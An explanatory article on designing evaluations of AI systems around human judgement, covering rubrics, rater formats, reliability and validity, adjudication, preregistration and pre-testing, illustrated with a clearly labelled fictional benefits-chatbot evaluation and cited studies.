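# Designing evaluations of AI systems around human judgement and human decisions

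## What people do in an evaluation of AI

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test of how well the system does something. In the simplest case, later events show the right answer. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, give the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 patients. The records showed whether each patient died or had a complication, so anyone could compare a prediction with the outcome. Other tasks leave no such record. To test a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, researchers used the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists as the right answer. Free text is even harder to evaluate because there is no single correct paragraph to compare a chatbot's answer with, so somebody has to read the answer and judge it.

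Researchers rely heavily on this kind of judgement but document it poorly. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) searched 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. They found 3,620 papers about generating long texts, and roughly half of those (1,891) used people to judge the outputs. The figure is approximate because language models sorted the papers, and about a fifth of those the team checked by hand did not belong. The team read 284 papers closely. Only around half described the instructions the human judges followed, and 46% reported how much the judges agreed.

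### When people have to judge

Some answers can be checked automatically, without a judge. Propel, a company that publishes guidance on food benefits in the United States, asks models for the maximum monthly benefit that a single person can get from SNAP, the federal programme once known as food stamps. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* describes a test in which an answer passes if it includes "$292". Code can be checked more strictly with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software faults for models to repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a repair succeeds if the tests for the fault now pass and the tests for the rest of the program still pass. In mathematics, proof assistants are software that checks whether a logical argument proves the stated claim, according to Scientific American's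 *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish what a preset rule can check, such as the arithmetic of a drug dose, from what requires interpretation, such as whether a clinical note captured what mattered in a visit. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It states that an evaluation needs an evaluator, human or machine, when its criterion has no mathematical definition and nobody has labelled the data beforehand.

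People write the rules for automatic checks too, and those rules can be wrong. Propel's check would pass an answer that gave the right sum but falsely said that single people cannot apply. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check an argument automatically, but only if someone has put it into the assistant's formal language. When OpenAI ran a model on the ten research-level problems of a challenge called First Proof, the attempts were ordinary mathematical arguments, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The organisers also found the checking difficult. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving,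 mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, they planned to hire mathematicians as anonymous reviewers for the second round.

Even when a program can do the marking, an evaluation may also need people because the outcome may depend on a user. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) studied caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help clients with SNAP. Each question in the study was multiple choice, with one right answer that experts had verified, so a program could have marked both the chatbot's suggestions and the caseworkers' answers. But the researchers wanted to know what caseworkers do with a chatbot's suggestions. Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49% of questions correctly, while those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was right 96% to 100% of the time answered 76% correctly. A test of the chatbot alone could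 not have produced the 76% figure, since a caseworker who copied every suggestion would have scored at least 96%.

### One answer, two verdicts

In October 2026, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam described in the Hindustan Times a public-service chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. To adapt her case, suppose a citizen asks such a chatbot whether she qualifies for a benefit and how to claim it, and the reply states the eligibility rules correctly but omits the deadline. One reviewer passes the reply because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it could miss her chance to apply.

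In measurement terms, the reply is an item, one thing for people to rate, and the reviewers are raters. They disagree about the construct, the quality that the evaluation sets out to measure. One rater took it to be factual accuracy and the other took it to be usefulness to a claimant, so reading the reply more carefully would not make their verdicts agree. To resolve this, Tallam argues, someone with authority must first decide what the system should help the citizen accomplish.

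That decision then goes into a rubric, the written criteria and scale points that raters apply. The reply passes if the only criterion is that it states the eligibility rules correctly, but fails if a second criterion requires it to give the citizen what she needs to claim in time. Rubrics used in practice are much longer. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of how well general-purpose models answer questions about SNAP, has 459 questions and 2,931 criteria, which policy experts validated. A model's score is the share of criteria that its answers meet.

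Reliability and validity describe the quality of a measurement. Reliability is how consistent the ratings would be if the same people, or others like them, repeated the rating. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. It is easy to mistake reliability for validity, because when raters agree, they seem to be right.

In an invented example, the chatbot answers 100 questions. It gets the eligibility rules right in 90 replies, but 30 of those omit the deadline. Five raters use the rubric that covers only eligibility, and all five pass the same 90 replies and fail the other 10. Reliability is therefore perfect and the reported pass rate is 90%, but only 60 of the replies would let a citizen claim in time. Adding more raters with the same rubric would not change the pass rate.

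Adding raters does not make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory from the social sciences to language models that act as judges, distinguishes random error from systematic error. If one rater skips a line, the error is random, and other raters' verdicts will tend to cancel it out. A missing criterion produces a systematic error, which every rater repeats. This is a problem of content validity, one of the types of validity the paper takes from earlier work, because the measurement leaves out a relevant part of the construct.

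Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a real case similar to that of the five raters, but with language models as the judges. Several models rated answers from a system that supports decisions in paediatrics, and their ratings agreed with one another more than with physicians' ratings. When the prompt called for a simple pass or fail, the models passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Human raters can also share errors, so agreement among them deserves the same suspicion.

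Low reliability is still a serious fault. If the two reviewers in Tallam's example each rated half of the chatbot's replies, the pass rate would depend partly on who rated which half. An agreement statistic can reveal that problem, but not a missing deadline.

### Four jobs

The term "human evaluation" loosely covers at least four jobs: writing the criteria, rating the outputs, settling disagreements between raters, and making decisions with the system's help.

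Teams can rarely finish writing evaluation criteria before anyone sees an output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people building automatic checks for a language model's outputs, found that they needed criteria to grade the outputs but also needed to grade outputs to discover their criteria. It called the resulting changes "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar revisions among domain experts and lay users, but questioned whether these people had come to understand the task better or were only reacting to quirks of the outputs they had read. It also matters who writes the criteria. In Tallam's account, an official knows whether the chatbot has quoted a rule accurately, while a citizen knows whether anyone could follow the instructions, and neither can replace the other.

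Raters apply the criteria to items. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the most common formats were a yes-or-no verdict (26% of papers) and a choice between two outputs (22%), followed closely by rating scales. The most common number of raters was three. Researchers often call raters annotators, but they also use that word for people who label a test set before the system has produced any output. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* distinguishes the two roles. The experts who verified the answer key for the caseworker study were annotators in the second, narrower sense, and marking was mechanical once the key existed.

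Then someone has to settle the disagreements, a step known as adjudication. Around 30% of the papers sampled by Mei and colleagues reported how they did this, most often by majority vote and less often by averaging or by discussion until the raters agreed. A vote is quick, but if two of three raters overlook the missing deadline, their mistake becomes the verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend first separating the criteria that have a right answer from those on which competent raters can differ. Whether a clinical note preserved the instruction to seek emergency care has a right answer, so if clinicians disagree about it, someone erred. Competent clinicians can differ on whether a note is complete enough, so that disagreement is worth keeping in the results. For the benefits chatbot, whether the deadline is present is the first kind of criterion, and whether the explanation is plain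 enough for a first-time claimant is probably the second.

Some disagreements require evaluators to revisit the criteria. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes two annotators who judged whether an AI agent had complied with a written policy. Following a procedure declared in advance, they met once and agreed that an episode complied if its final state did, even if the agent had made and corrected missteps along the way. They then judged the episodes again, independently. The paper still identifies policy compliance as the point on which agreement was comparatively hard to reach. Other disagreements are about priorities, such as whether a customer service bot should offer a refund at once or try troubleshooting first. Tallam argues that the institution should settle these, and that leaving them to a vote among hired raters abdicates its responsibility.

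*Position* (2025) uses the term "measurement instrument" for the procedures and artefacts that yield a measurement, including the guidelines for annotators, the scoring rules and the method of combining scores. The people described above, who write criteria, rate and adjudicate, are part of that instrument, whereas people who make decisions with the system's help are part of what is being measured, as the caseworkers in Los Angeles were.

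An evaluator should treat a rater's mistakes differently from a caseworker's. If a rater misapplies the rubric, the measurement is faulty, and the evaluator should retrain the rater or repair the rubric. When a caseworker follows a wrong suggestion from the chatbot, the mistake is evidence about the chatbot in use, so the evaluator must leave it in the data. It also makes sense to train raters until they apply the rubric as intended, but training caseworkers to spot the chatbot's errors would invalidate the experiment if caseworkers in ordinary service will get no such training.

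The two SNAP evaluations divide the jobs differently. Gosciak and colleagues had quality-control experts verify the questions and answers, then measured 125 caseworkers. Vals AI had experts validate the rubrics, but used one language model to rate the answers and another to play the client. Nobody in its evaluation made a decision about a benefit. The leading Vals AI score in mid-October 2026, 76.93% of criteria met, therefore measures what the answers contained, not how many claimants would have acted correctly on them.

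### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

"Human in the loop" can refer to a person in an evaluation or in a deployed system, and Gosciak and colleagues use it for both. In an evaluation, people judge or decide on a chosen set of items, and their responses are data. In a deployed system, the person is a safeguard, such as an official who reads and approves each of a chatbot's replies before it reaches a citizen.

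The official's approvals are poor ratings of the system's replies. She works on whatever cases arrive, often without a rubric, and rejecting a reply takes her time. She also reads the system's reply before forming her own view, which can pull her judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Tallam complains in the Hindustan Times that vendors sell such approvals as human review.

The presence of an approver does not show that errors get caught. Gosciak and colleagues chose to study caseworkers partly because trained professionals can stop a wrong answer before it reaches a client. In their experiment, an incorrect suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by about two-thirds on easy questions, which most caseworkers answered correctly without suggestions. An evaluation should include the approver among the people it studies and measure whether the safeguard works.

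### The order of work

An evaluation that rests on human judgement goes through six steps. For the benefits chatbot they might run as follows.

1. Specify. The team writes down the construct (a citizen who follows the reply can claim in time), the items, the raters, the questions they will answer and the rule that turns ratings into a result. This document is the design specification.
2. Pre-test. A few raters try the rubric on a small batch of replies. With luck, someone asks what to do about a missing deadline.
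3. Validate. The team checks that scores follow the construct. If it deletes the deadline from a good reply, the score should fall.
4. Calibrate. Raters practise on replies for which the team already has an accepted verdict, until they apply the rubric in the same, intended way.
5. Collect. Raters judge the real items independently.
6. Analyse. The team applies the rule from the specification and reports how uncertain the result is.

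Validation comes before calibration because training people on a faulty rubric teaches them to agree on the wrong thing, as the example of the five raters shows.

Mei and colleagues used much the same process in a study where raters coded what research papers disclosed. They drew their criteria from the literature on reproducible science and tested them in four rounds of five papers, revising them after each round. New coders then trained for three weeks. They coded ten papers, discussed their differences with the lead authors one to one, and coded five more before receiving their own batches. A lead author later rechecked 105 of the papers that others had coded. Validation was the weakest step, because the team that wrote the criteria also agreed that they were suitable, and a check by outsiders would have been stronger evidence.

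The steps overlapped in places because the authors rewrote ambiguous definitions when the training discussions exposed them. This saved work, because a team that discovers an ambiguity during collection, such as a missing deadline, has to correct the rubric and go back over every batch it has already rated.

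## Writing the design specification

A design specification should expose gaps like the missing deadline before anyone rates a reply. Its entries also depend on one another. To find out whether citizens can claim a benefit in time, a team needs questions from citizens who face a deadline, raters who know the deadline, and a scoring rule that marks a reply down for omitting it. If different people make these choices at different times, the evaluation may fail to answer the question even if each choice is sensible.

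Suppose an agency has built the benefits chatbot and must decide whether to put it on its public website. The specification entries below and all their figures are fictional.

### Working back from the claim

Designers of school tests keep the entries in a specification consistent with each other by using evidence-centred design, a method Mislevy and colleagues set out in 2003. The designer first states the claim the result should support, then decides what evidence would justify believing it, and only then writes a task that would produce that evidence. For example, if a school wants to claim that a pupil needs extra reading lessons, the evidence is how well she understands a passage she has not seen before, so the task must include such a passage, with questions she cannot answer from general knowledge.

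The claim about the chatbot is that a citizen who follows its replies can apply in time. Replies that state the correct deadline would be evidence for this claim, but only some questions will elicit them, such as one from a woman who lost her job seven weeks ago and must apply within eight weeks of losing it. An agency that started from its own list of frequently asked questions for convenience might never ask the chatbot a question where the deadline mattered.

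Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapted the method to benchmarks, the standard sets of test items on which researchers compare AI systems. The designers of a benchmark first state its intended use: which systems it is for, who will use the results, and how those users should interpret them. They then work through five modules:

- capability: what the benchmark measures, and why the intended use calls for it
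- content: the pool of available items
- adaptation: how testers prompt or tune each system
- assembly: which items from the pool the test uses
- evidence: how a response becomes a score, and how scores become a result

In every module, the designers have to describe their choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence. They do this by answering the 20 questions on a worksheet.

Liu and colleagues filled in the worksheet for three well-known benchmarks. They found that the creators mostly described what they had done and seldom explained why it would measure the intended capability. For example, HELM, a broad test of language models, uses a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things. BoolQ was not designed for that purpose, and Liu and colleagues found no argument that it was suitable. HELM also uses at most 1,000 items from each dataset,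 and its creators did not describe how they picked them. When creators did give a reason for a scoring method, it was often only that the method was standard or that earlier work had used it.

The evidence is limited, because Liu and colleagues, who invented the worksheet, assessed only three benchmarks and relied on the published papers alone. They left to later research the question of whether the worksheet helps people build better benchmarks. Still, giving reasons as the worksheet requires takes little effort. A team can write next to each entry in its specification why the decision calls for it, which makes it easy to spot entries justified only by "we did it this way last year".

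All three benchmarks used automatic scoring. When people do the scoring, the team must also specify in the evidence module who rates, what the raters see and what happens when they disagree.

### The decision, the construct and the items

A specification opens with the decision that the result will inform. At the agency, the head of benefits will decide whether to open the chatbot to the public, limit it to staff who check each reply, or send it back to the developers. This decision affects later entries in the specification. To judge whether the chatbot is good enough for the public, she needs to know how often it fails. If she were choosing between two versions, raters could just compare their replies.

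The team then breaks the construct down into parts that a rater can judge, because people interpret broad words differently. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 15 practitioners at IBM wrote criteria for a language model to use in judging texts. One task was to write a criterion for how inclusive an emailed invitation to an office party was. Some participants required the invitation to mention the holidays of many cultures, others required it to mention no particular culture, and one checked that the gifts stayed within a $40 budget.

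Definitions do not always solve this problem. In the 2025 paper *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues asked 20 people to judge the honesty and comprehensibility of texts that four language models had written for a simulated workplace assistant. The researchers split honesty into correctness, adherence to the source text, relevance and completeness, and defined each for the participants. In interviews afterwards, 45% of participants still said they had difficulty deciding whether a text was honest. They associated honesty with emotions, or thought they would have to know what the author, a language model, had intended. Participants also had trouble distinguishing fluency from readability.

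A team can borrow from lists of qualities that others have measured. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 healthcare studies in which people evaluated the output of language models. It sorts what these studies measured into 17 dimensions under five headings, together called QUEST. The headings cover the quality of the information, the model's understanding and reasoning, its writing style, the safety of its answers, and users' trust in it. Quality of information has seven dimensions, including accuracy, comprehensiveness and currency (whether the information is up to date).

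Such a list is a good reminder. The agency might have thought of accuracy but overlooked currency, and a chatbot that quotes last year's income limit fails on currency. But Tam and colleagues collected the dimensions researchers had chosen to measure, which may not be the ones a particular decision requires, and they adapted most of their definitions from a general dictionary. A team still has to choose among the dimensions and define them for its own case.

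The agency settles on four parts. The reply must state the current eligibility rules correctly for the person's circumstances, give the deadline for her claim, name the first step and the documents she needs, and be clear to someone who has never claimed before. The agency leaves out empathy, which is on the QUEST list, and records that it did so because empathy has little effect on whether she can claim in time.

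After defining the construct, the specification defines the population of items, meaning everything the result should apply to. Here, that is all the questions citizens ask in a year about whether they qualify and how to claim. The agency will draw a sample of 300 from last year's emails and telephone notes. Only 5% of last year's questions came from people with less than two weeks left to claim, so a simple random sample would include only about 15 of these urgent questions. The agency will instead draw 60 urgent questions and 240 others, both at random, and give the urgent ones their true weight of 5% in the overall result.

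Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the specification must also define which replies to evaluate. Popp and colleagues collected 20 responses from each of four models and kept each model's best and worst to cover the range of quality. GPT-4 had the highest average because its worst text was better than the other models' worst texts. It would have lost first place if the team had kept only each model's best text, because other models' best texts beat GPT-4's. The agency evaluates the chatbot's first reply to each question, using a named version with fixed settings, because most citizens will act on the first reply they get.

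### The rating question and its scale

Raters can answer in several formats. On a Likert scale, they mark a point between, say, "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", though people often use the name for any graded scale with a few points. For each yes/no criterion, they decide whether a reply does one particular thing. In a pairwise choice, they see two replies and pick the better one. In best–worst scaling, they see a small set of replies, often four, and pick the best and the worst.

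Popp and colleagues tried all four formats on the same eight texts, with five people per format. The table shows how they scored the answers and how long raters took. The number of judgements follows from their design.

| Format | How the answers became a score | Judgements per rater | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | Mean rating | 80 | 26 minutes |
| Yes/no criteria | Number of "yes" answers | 80 | 33 minutes |
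| Best–worst, sets of four | +1 for each "best", −1 for each "worst" | 56 | 38 minutes |
| Pairwise choice | Number of wins | 280 | 61 minutes |

Pairwise choice took longest because there were so many pairs. Eight texts form 28 pairs (*k* texts form *k*(*k* − 1)/2), and raters compared each pair on ten criteria. A single pairwise judgement took about 13 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for a rating on the five-point scale. Pairwise choice is therefore slow for ranking many systems but quick for comparing two versions of one chatbot. Best–worst scaling appears quicker than it is because its raters judged only two criteria, honesty and comprehensibility, while the others judged all ten.

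GPT-4 ranked first in every format, but the order of the other models varied, and the rankings from pairwise choice and best–worst scaling did not correlate at all. With four models and five raters per format, chance alone could have produced these differences. Popp and colleagues favour the five-point scale because they estimate that comparing the eight texts would take 13 raters on that scale and more than 150 in any other format. Those estimates rest on the same five raters per format, so they are too unreliable to plan a study around. The team also did not test whether raters would give the same answers a second time.

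*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) provides evidence in favour of yes/no criteria. The Google team split Likert questions for rating health advice into a much larger number of narrow yes/no questions, and raters agreed significantly more on the yes/no questions. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which rises as different raters' scores for the same item get closer together.

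The full list was too long for human raters, so the team had a language model remove the questions that did not apply to a given reply. Its relevance decisions matched those of a panel of three medical experts 77% of the time, which was accurate enough to preserve the gain in agreement. According to a caption in Google's announcement, raters took about half as long with the shortened list as with the Likert questions, although the main text could be read as comparing it with the full yes/no list instead.

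The Google team also tested whether scores in each format would fall when answers got worse. For 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, a model answered health questions once with the person's full data and once without the key test results. Scores from the yes/no questions fell reliably for the poorer answers, while Likert scores fell less and inconsistently. A program rated the answers in this test, so the result may not hold for human raters.

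Yes/no criteria help raters agree, but they limit what raters can record. Whoever writes the questions decides in advance what matters, and a rater has nowhere to record a fault that no question covers. Raters also can't mark an answer as partly right. A reply that gives the month of the deadline but not the day has to count as either right or wrong, and two of the five people who used yes/no criteria for Popp and colleagues asked for options such as "partly true".

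A graded scale records differences of degree, but its scores lack a shared meaning, because one rater's 3 may be another's 4. The scores also give developers little information about what to fix, since a 3 for usefulness could reflect a missing deadline or a clumsy sentence.

Pairwise choice doesn't require raters to agree on what a score of 3 means, and small differences are easier to see side by side. But it doesn't measure how good either reply is on its own, so if both omit the deadline, one of them still wins. Best–worst scaling has the same weakness. Picking the best and worst of four replies also leaves the middle two unranked, though it settles the other five of the six possible pairs.

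Ashktorab and colleagues had their 15 practitioners write criteria for six tasks. In three, the model judged texts one at a time against a rubric (direct assessment), and in the other three it compared them in pairs (pairwise comparison). Seven practitioners preferred direct assessment, mainly because it was clearer and gave them more control. The others either preferred pairwise comparison, which some found easier when a quality was subjective or hard to define, or said their preference depended on the task. Participants found neither approach significantly more demanding.

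They also ran an average of 0.72 more evaluations per task with direct assessment. They may have been more engaged, or a rubric may have taken more attempts to get right. A language model applied the criteria, so the study is evidence about what suits the people who write them. It doesn't show how well human raters would judge in either format.

The agency's decision depends on how often replies fail and why, which rules out the two comparative formats. It uses yes/no criteria for the content and a graded scale for clarity, where degree matters:

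1. Does the reply state correctly the eligibility rules that apply to this person? (yes / no / cannot tell)
2. Does it give the correct date by which she must claim? (yes / no / cannot tell)
3. Does it name the first step and every document she needs? (yes / no / cannot tell)
4. How easily could someone who has never claimed before follow the reply? (five points, each with its own description, from "could not follow it" to "could follow it without help")

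Trials with raters will probably change this wording before the agency fixes it.

### What the rater sees

Ratings also depend on the interface. In the preregistered study *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues observed the same 20 people who took part in the comparison of formats. The definitions of the criteria appeared only when a rater held the mouse over a small icon, after a delay, and clicking the icon sent the rater back to the top of the page. Most participants struggled to find the instructions and definitions. Some of the confusion about honesty may therefore have come from the interface rather than the concept.

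The team then redesigned the form for the five-point scale. It added an introductory page, put the definitions in fold-out text that looked like a link, kept the source text and the generated text visible while raters scrolled, and put all the criteria into one grid. Five new people rated the same eight texts. They chose the middle point 33 times, compared with 59 times out of 400 ratings in the first group. They also took 16 minutes longer on average, mostly because they wrote more comments. Two of the five still had trouble finding the definitions.

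Mertsiotaki and colleagues take the fall in middle ratings as a sign of more careful judgement. That is plausible, but the cause is uncertain because the redesign changed the scale's labels as well as its layout, and different people did the rating. Their evidence that agreement improved is even weaker. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.965 to 0.975, but the same confidence interval, −0.18 to 0.26, is printed beside both values and contains neither.

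The agency's raters see the citizen's question, the chatbot's reply and a one-page summary of the current rules side by side, with the full wording of each criterion on the same screen. The instructions tell them to check facts against the summary and to use the question to decide which facts the citizen needs. This needs to be explicit because many of the Fraunhofer participants did not know whether to compare a generated text with the source or with the question. Raters do not see one another's answers.

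### Raters, allocation and disagreements

The criteria determine who can rate. Benefits officers answer the first three questions, and people who have never claimed the benefit answer the fourth, in line with Tallam's point that officials and citizens know different things.

Two officers, chosen at random from a group of six, rate each reply, and each officer receives replies in a random order. Random allocation matters because some officers are stricter than others. If one strict officer rated all the urgent questions, the chatbot would seem to handle those worse than it does. The agency stores each rating with a code for the officer, a code for the reply and the time.

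The specification must then state how to settle disagreements, because this rule can greatly change the result. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates how much of the world's work could be done by AI agents, meaning language models that can use tools such as a web browser. Two language models rated 18,796 descriptions of work tasks on four levels, from no meaningful role for an agent to full delegation. They disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and the study used the lower level in those cases, a rule fixed in advance. It found that workers could hand over 35.2% of task time worldwide at least in part. Using only the model that gave higher ratings overall would have raised the figure to 51.4%, and a rule that took the higher level for each task would have produced at least that.

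At the agency, the first three questions have right answers. If the two officers disagree, or if either answers "cannot tell", a senior officer checks the reply against the rules without knowing who gave which answer. Raters can reasonably differ on clarity, so the agency reports the average and spread of those ratings without adjudicating them.

### From ratings to a decision

Some items and ratings will be unusable, and the team has to define these exclusions before anyone knows how they would affect the result. The agency excludes duplicate questions and questions about other benefits. Two staff members decide which questions these are from the question alone, before the chatbot has answered. The agency also excludes an officer's ratings if she helped to build the chatbot. An error message from the chatbot counts as a failure rather than an exclusion, because the citizen got no help.

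Next the team states how ratings combine into a score. Suppose 100 replies all meet the criteria on eligibility and documents, but 30 omit the deadline. The replies meet 270 of 300 criteria, so the average score is 90%. If a reply passes only when it meets all three criteria, the pass rate is 70%. Averaging is useful to developers who want to see gradual improvement, and Vals AI scores its test of SNAP answers this way. The agency requires all three criteria because an accurate list of documents doesn't help a citizen who misses the deadline.

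Under the stricter rule, each added criterion can only lower the pass rate. If replies met each of ten independent criteria 95% of the time, about 60% would meet all ten. A pass rate therefore means little without the list of criteria, and the team should settle the list and the threshold together.

The final entry is the threshold for action. The head of benefits will open the chatbot to the public if at least 90% of replies pass, limit it to staff if between 75% and 90% pass, and otherwise send it back. She chose 90% because an earlier check of the telephone service found that staff gave complete answers in 90% of calls. Because the pass rate depends partly on which questions happen to be drawn, she will compare the lower end of its uncertainty range with the thresholds. The chatbot must also average at least 4 out of 5 for clarity before it goes public.

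### Registering the design and departing from it

Once results are in, a team can easily convince itself that a threshold was too strict or that some awkward items never belonged in the sample. Registration guards against this. Before collecting data, the team deposits a dated copy of its specification with an outside party, so that anyone can later compare the plan with what happened.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño registered their design on 21 October 2026 with the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers deposit study plans. The registration covered the hypotheses, the rubric, the choice of models and the analysis. To freeze the rubric, they recorded its hash, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters even one character. Their scoring program would not start unless the rubric file matched the recorded hash.

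A design should be frozen only after trials have exposed its faults. The pair first tested the procedure on at most 300 tasks and discarded those ratings. They found that a model's ratings changed when it rated 25 tasks at once instead of one at a time. The average rating also rose from 1.33 to 1.64, on a scale from 0 to 3, when the surrounding software told the model that it was a coding agent. They fixed both conditions before the main run.

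Even so, they departed from the plan in an important way. To check the models' ratings, they had registered that three people would each rate the same 1,500 tasks without seeing the models' answers. To save time and money, a group led by Jiménez Londoño, with help from student raters, instead rated 300 of the tasks, and nobody recorded who rated which task. The group's ratings agreed closely with the models' consensus, with a weighted kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But this measures agreement with a single set of ratings, produced under an author's direction. Agreement among the human raters cannot be calculated, so readers cannot tell whether another group would have given similar ratings. Recording each rater's initials and having two people rate a few dozen of the tasks would have provided at least a rough estimate of that agreement.

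The authors made this departure from the registered plan before opening the main results. They dated and explained it, kept the acceptance threshold they had registered, and described the missing agreement figure as a limitation. They leave the registered check for a second version of the paper. The registration is closed to the public until 31 January 2027, so until then outsiders have to rely on the authors' account of the original plan.

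In another departure, made after they had seen results, they dropped four countries whose employment figures by occupation did not add up to the national total. A late exclusion like this can bias a result, so they also calculated the worldwide figure with the four countries included. It was 35.20%, compared with 35.17% without them.

Registration also made it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result. The authors had stated beforehand that their index would add little to older measures of how exposed occupations are to AI if it correlated with them above 0.80. The two correlations were 0.93 and 0.89. They reported that their prediction had failed and dropped their claim to a new ranking of occupations, but they still argue that the index adds detail on how far delegation can go and what prevents it.

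The agency can do much the same at almost no cost by sending the specification to its auditor before the first officer rates a reply, and by keeping a log of departures from it. Each entry gives the date, the reason, whether anyone had already seen results, and, where possible, what the result would have been under the original plan. If two of the six officers fall ill halfway through, the auditor can see from the log when the other four took over their replies. Because the agency stored a code with every rating, the auditor can also check whether those four were stricter than the two who left.

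## Pre-testing in small rounds

The agency's specification now has four rating questions, but only the people who wrote them have read them. A pre-test shows how other people interpret the questions while they are still easy to change.

First, a few raters think aloud while they rate a handful of replies, and the team rewrites whatever the raters misunderstood. Raters then work silently through a fresh batch under the conditions of the main study. The team finds out why they disagreed on each criterion, revises the rubric again and repeats the pilot on new replies. A team usually learns more from several small rounds than from one large one, because an obvious fault can hide a subtler one. For example, while officers are still arguing about whether a missing deadline counts as "no" or "cannot tell", the team can easily miss that they also count the eight weeks from different days.

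The agency's pre-test below, including all its figures, is invented.

### Listening to raters think

Survey researchers call the think-aloud session a cognitive interview. Le, Wang and colleagues held four of them before surveying 492 people in the United States about sensors and cameras at work (*Exploring Smart Commercial Building Occupants' Perceptions and Notification Preferences*, 2023). The interviewees, who were students and university staff from outside the research team, thought aloud as they answered and commented on each question. After these interviews and several pilots, the team reworded questions, added answer options and highlighted phrases that people might overlook, such as "at your workplace". A rubric for evaluating AI is also a set of questions, and people misread it in the same ways.

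Four interviews will probably catch a common misreading of a question but miss a rare one. If a share *p* of all raters would misread the question, the chance that at least one of *n* interviewees misreads it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Four interviews therefore have a 68% chance of exposing a misreading that a quarter of raters share, but only a 19% chance of exposing one that affects a rater in twenty.

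At the agency, an interviewer sits with three benefits officers, one at a time, while each rates six replies. She doesn't explain the rubric, because she wants to know how the officers understand it from the text alone. She asks each officer what "correct date" means and how they chose their answers, and notes where they reread a question or look something up.

One reply, to the woman who lost her job seven weeks ago, gets the eligibility rules and the documents right but omits the deadline. The rubric asks, "Does it give the correct date by which she must claim?" The first officer answers "no". The second answers "cannot tell", because there is no date to check. The third answers "yes", because the reply links to a page that gives the deadline. All three noticed the omission, so telling them to read more carefully would not resolve their disagreement. A spreadsheet of their answers would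 have shown the disagreement without the reasons for it.

The team rewrites the question as "Does the reply itself state the date by which this person must claim, and is that date right?" They add a note that a missing date, or one that appears only behind a link, counts as "no". Officers should use "cannot tell" only when they cannot work out the right date themselves.

The interviewer also asks about answers the officers agree on. Two of them pass another reply, but one has checked the date against the rules and the other has only checked that there is a date. They would have disagreed about a reply with a wrong date.

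### A pilot on fresh replies

People probably read more carefully when they have to explain themselves, so the next round imitates the main study. Two officers, each working alone, rate 20 new replies on the screen that raters will eventually use. The agency picks these replies deliberately, because only 5% of citizens' questions are urgent and a random batch of 20 would contain no urgent ones about 36% of the time. The batch it picks includes replies to eight urgent questions and some replies that staff already know to be bad.

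The team records more than the ratings:

| Record | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| Time per reply | Slow ratings may mean that officers have to look up a fact; very fast ones may mean that they stop reading early |
| Skipped questions and "cannot tell" | Missing information, or a question that does not apply to the reply |
| Scale points nobody used | Descriptions that fit no real reply, or a batch with too little variety |
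| Agreement on each criterion | Which criteria to examine first |
| Comments | Faults that no question covers |

The pilot should also test the software and the data file. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had language models interview people in Germany about migration. In pre-tests, some respondents felt that the voice interviewer interrupted them while they were still thinking, and some were unsure whether it could hear them. The team adjusted the timing and added an on-screen message. Research assistants also posed as respondents who talked nonsense or tried to sabotage the interview, and recorded the model's behaviour on a checklist.

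OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the fieldwork was due to start, so the team tried it in a pre-test. The interviewer did markedly worse with it than with the older GPT-4o, losing focus and asking so many follow-up questions that the interviews ran far too long, so the team used GPT-4o for the main study. This is weak evidence about GPT-5 as an interviewer, because the team had developed its prompts on the older model. But it does show that pre-test results may not hold for a new version. If the developers update the benefits chatbot after the pilot, the agency needs another round of pre-testing, since the new version may make mistakes that the rubric does not cover.

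Wuttke and colleagues did not catch one serious fault in their pre-tests. Respondents had to type in an ID number that linked their interview to their survey answers, and the team could not match the two records for about a quarter of them. Others did not finish the interview. Of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview format, only 571 remained in the analysis. The team recommends passing the ID number on automatically. Researchers can look for faults like this by processing their pilot data through to the final merged file and counting the records.

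### Why raters disagree

In the agency's pilot, the two officers give different answers about the deadline for 6 of the 20 replies. The team can see from the 70% agreement rate that something is wrong, but not what to change. Someone therefore goes through the six replies with both officers and finds that the disagreements come from unclear wording, missing information and a real difference of view.

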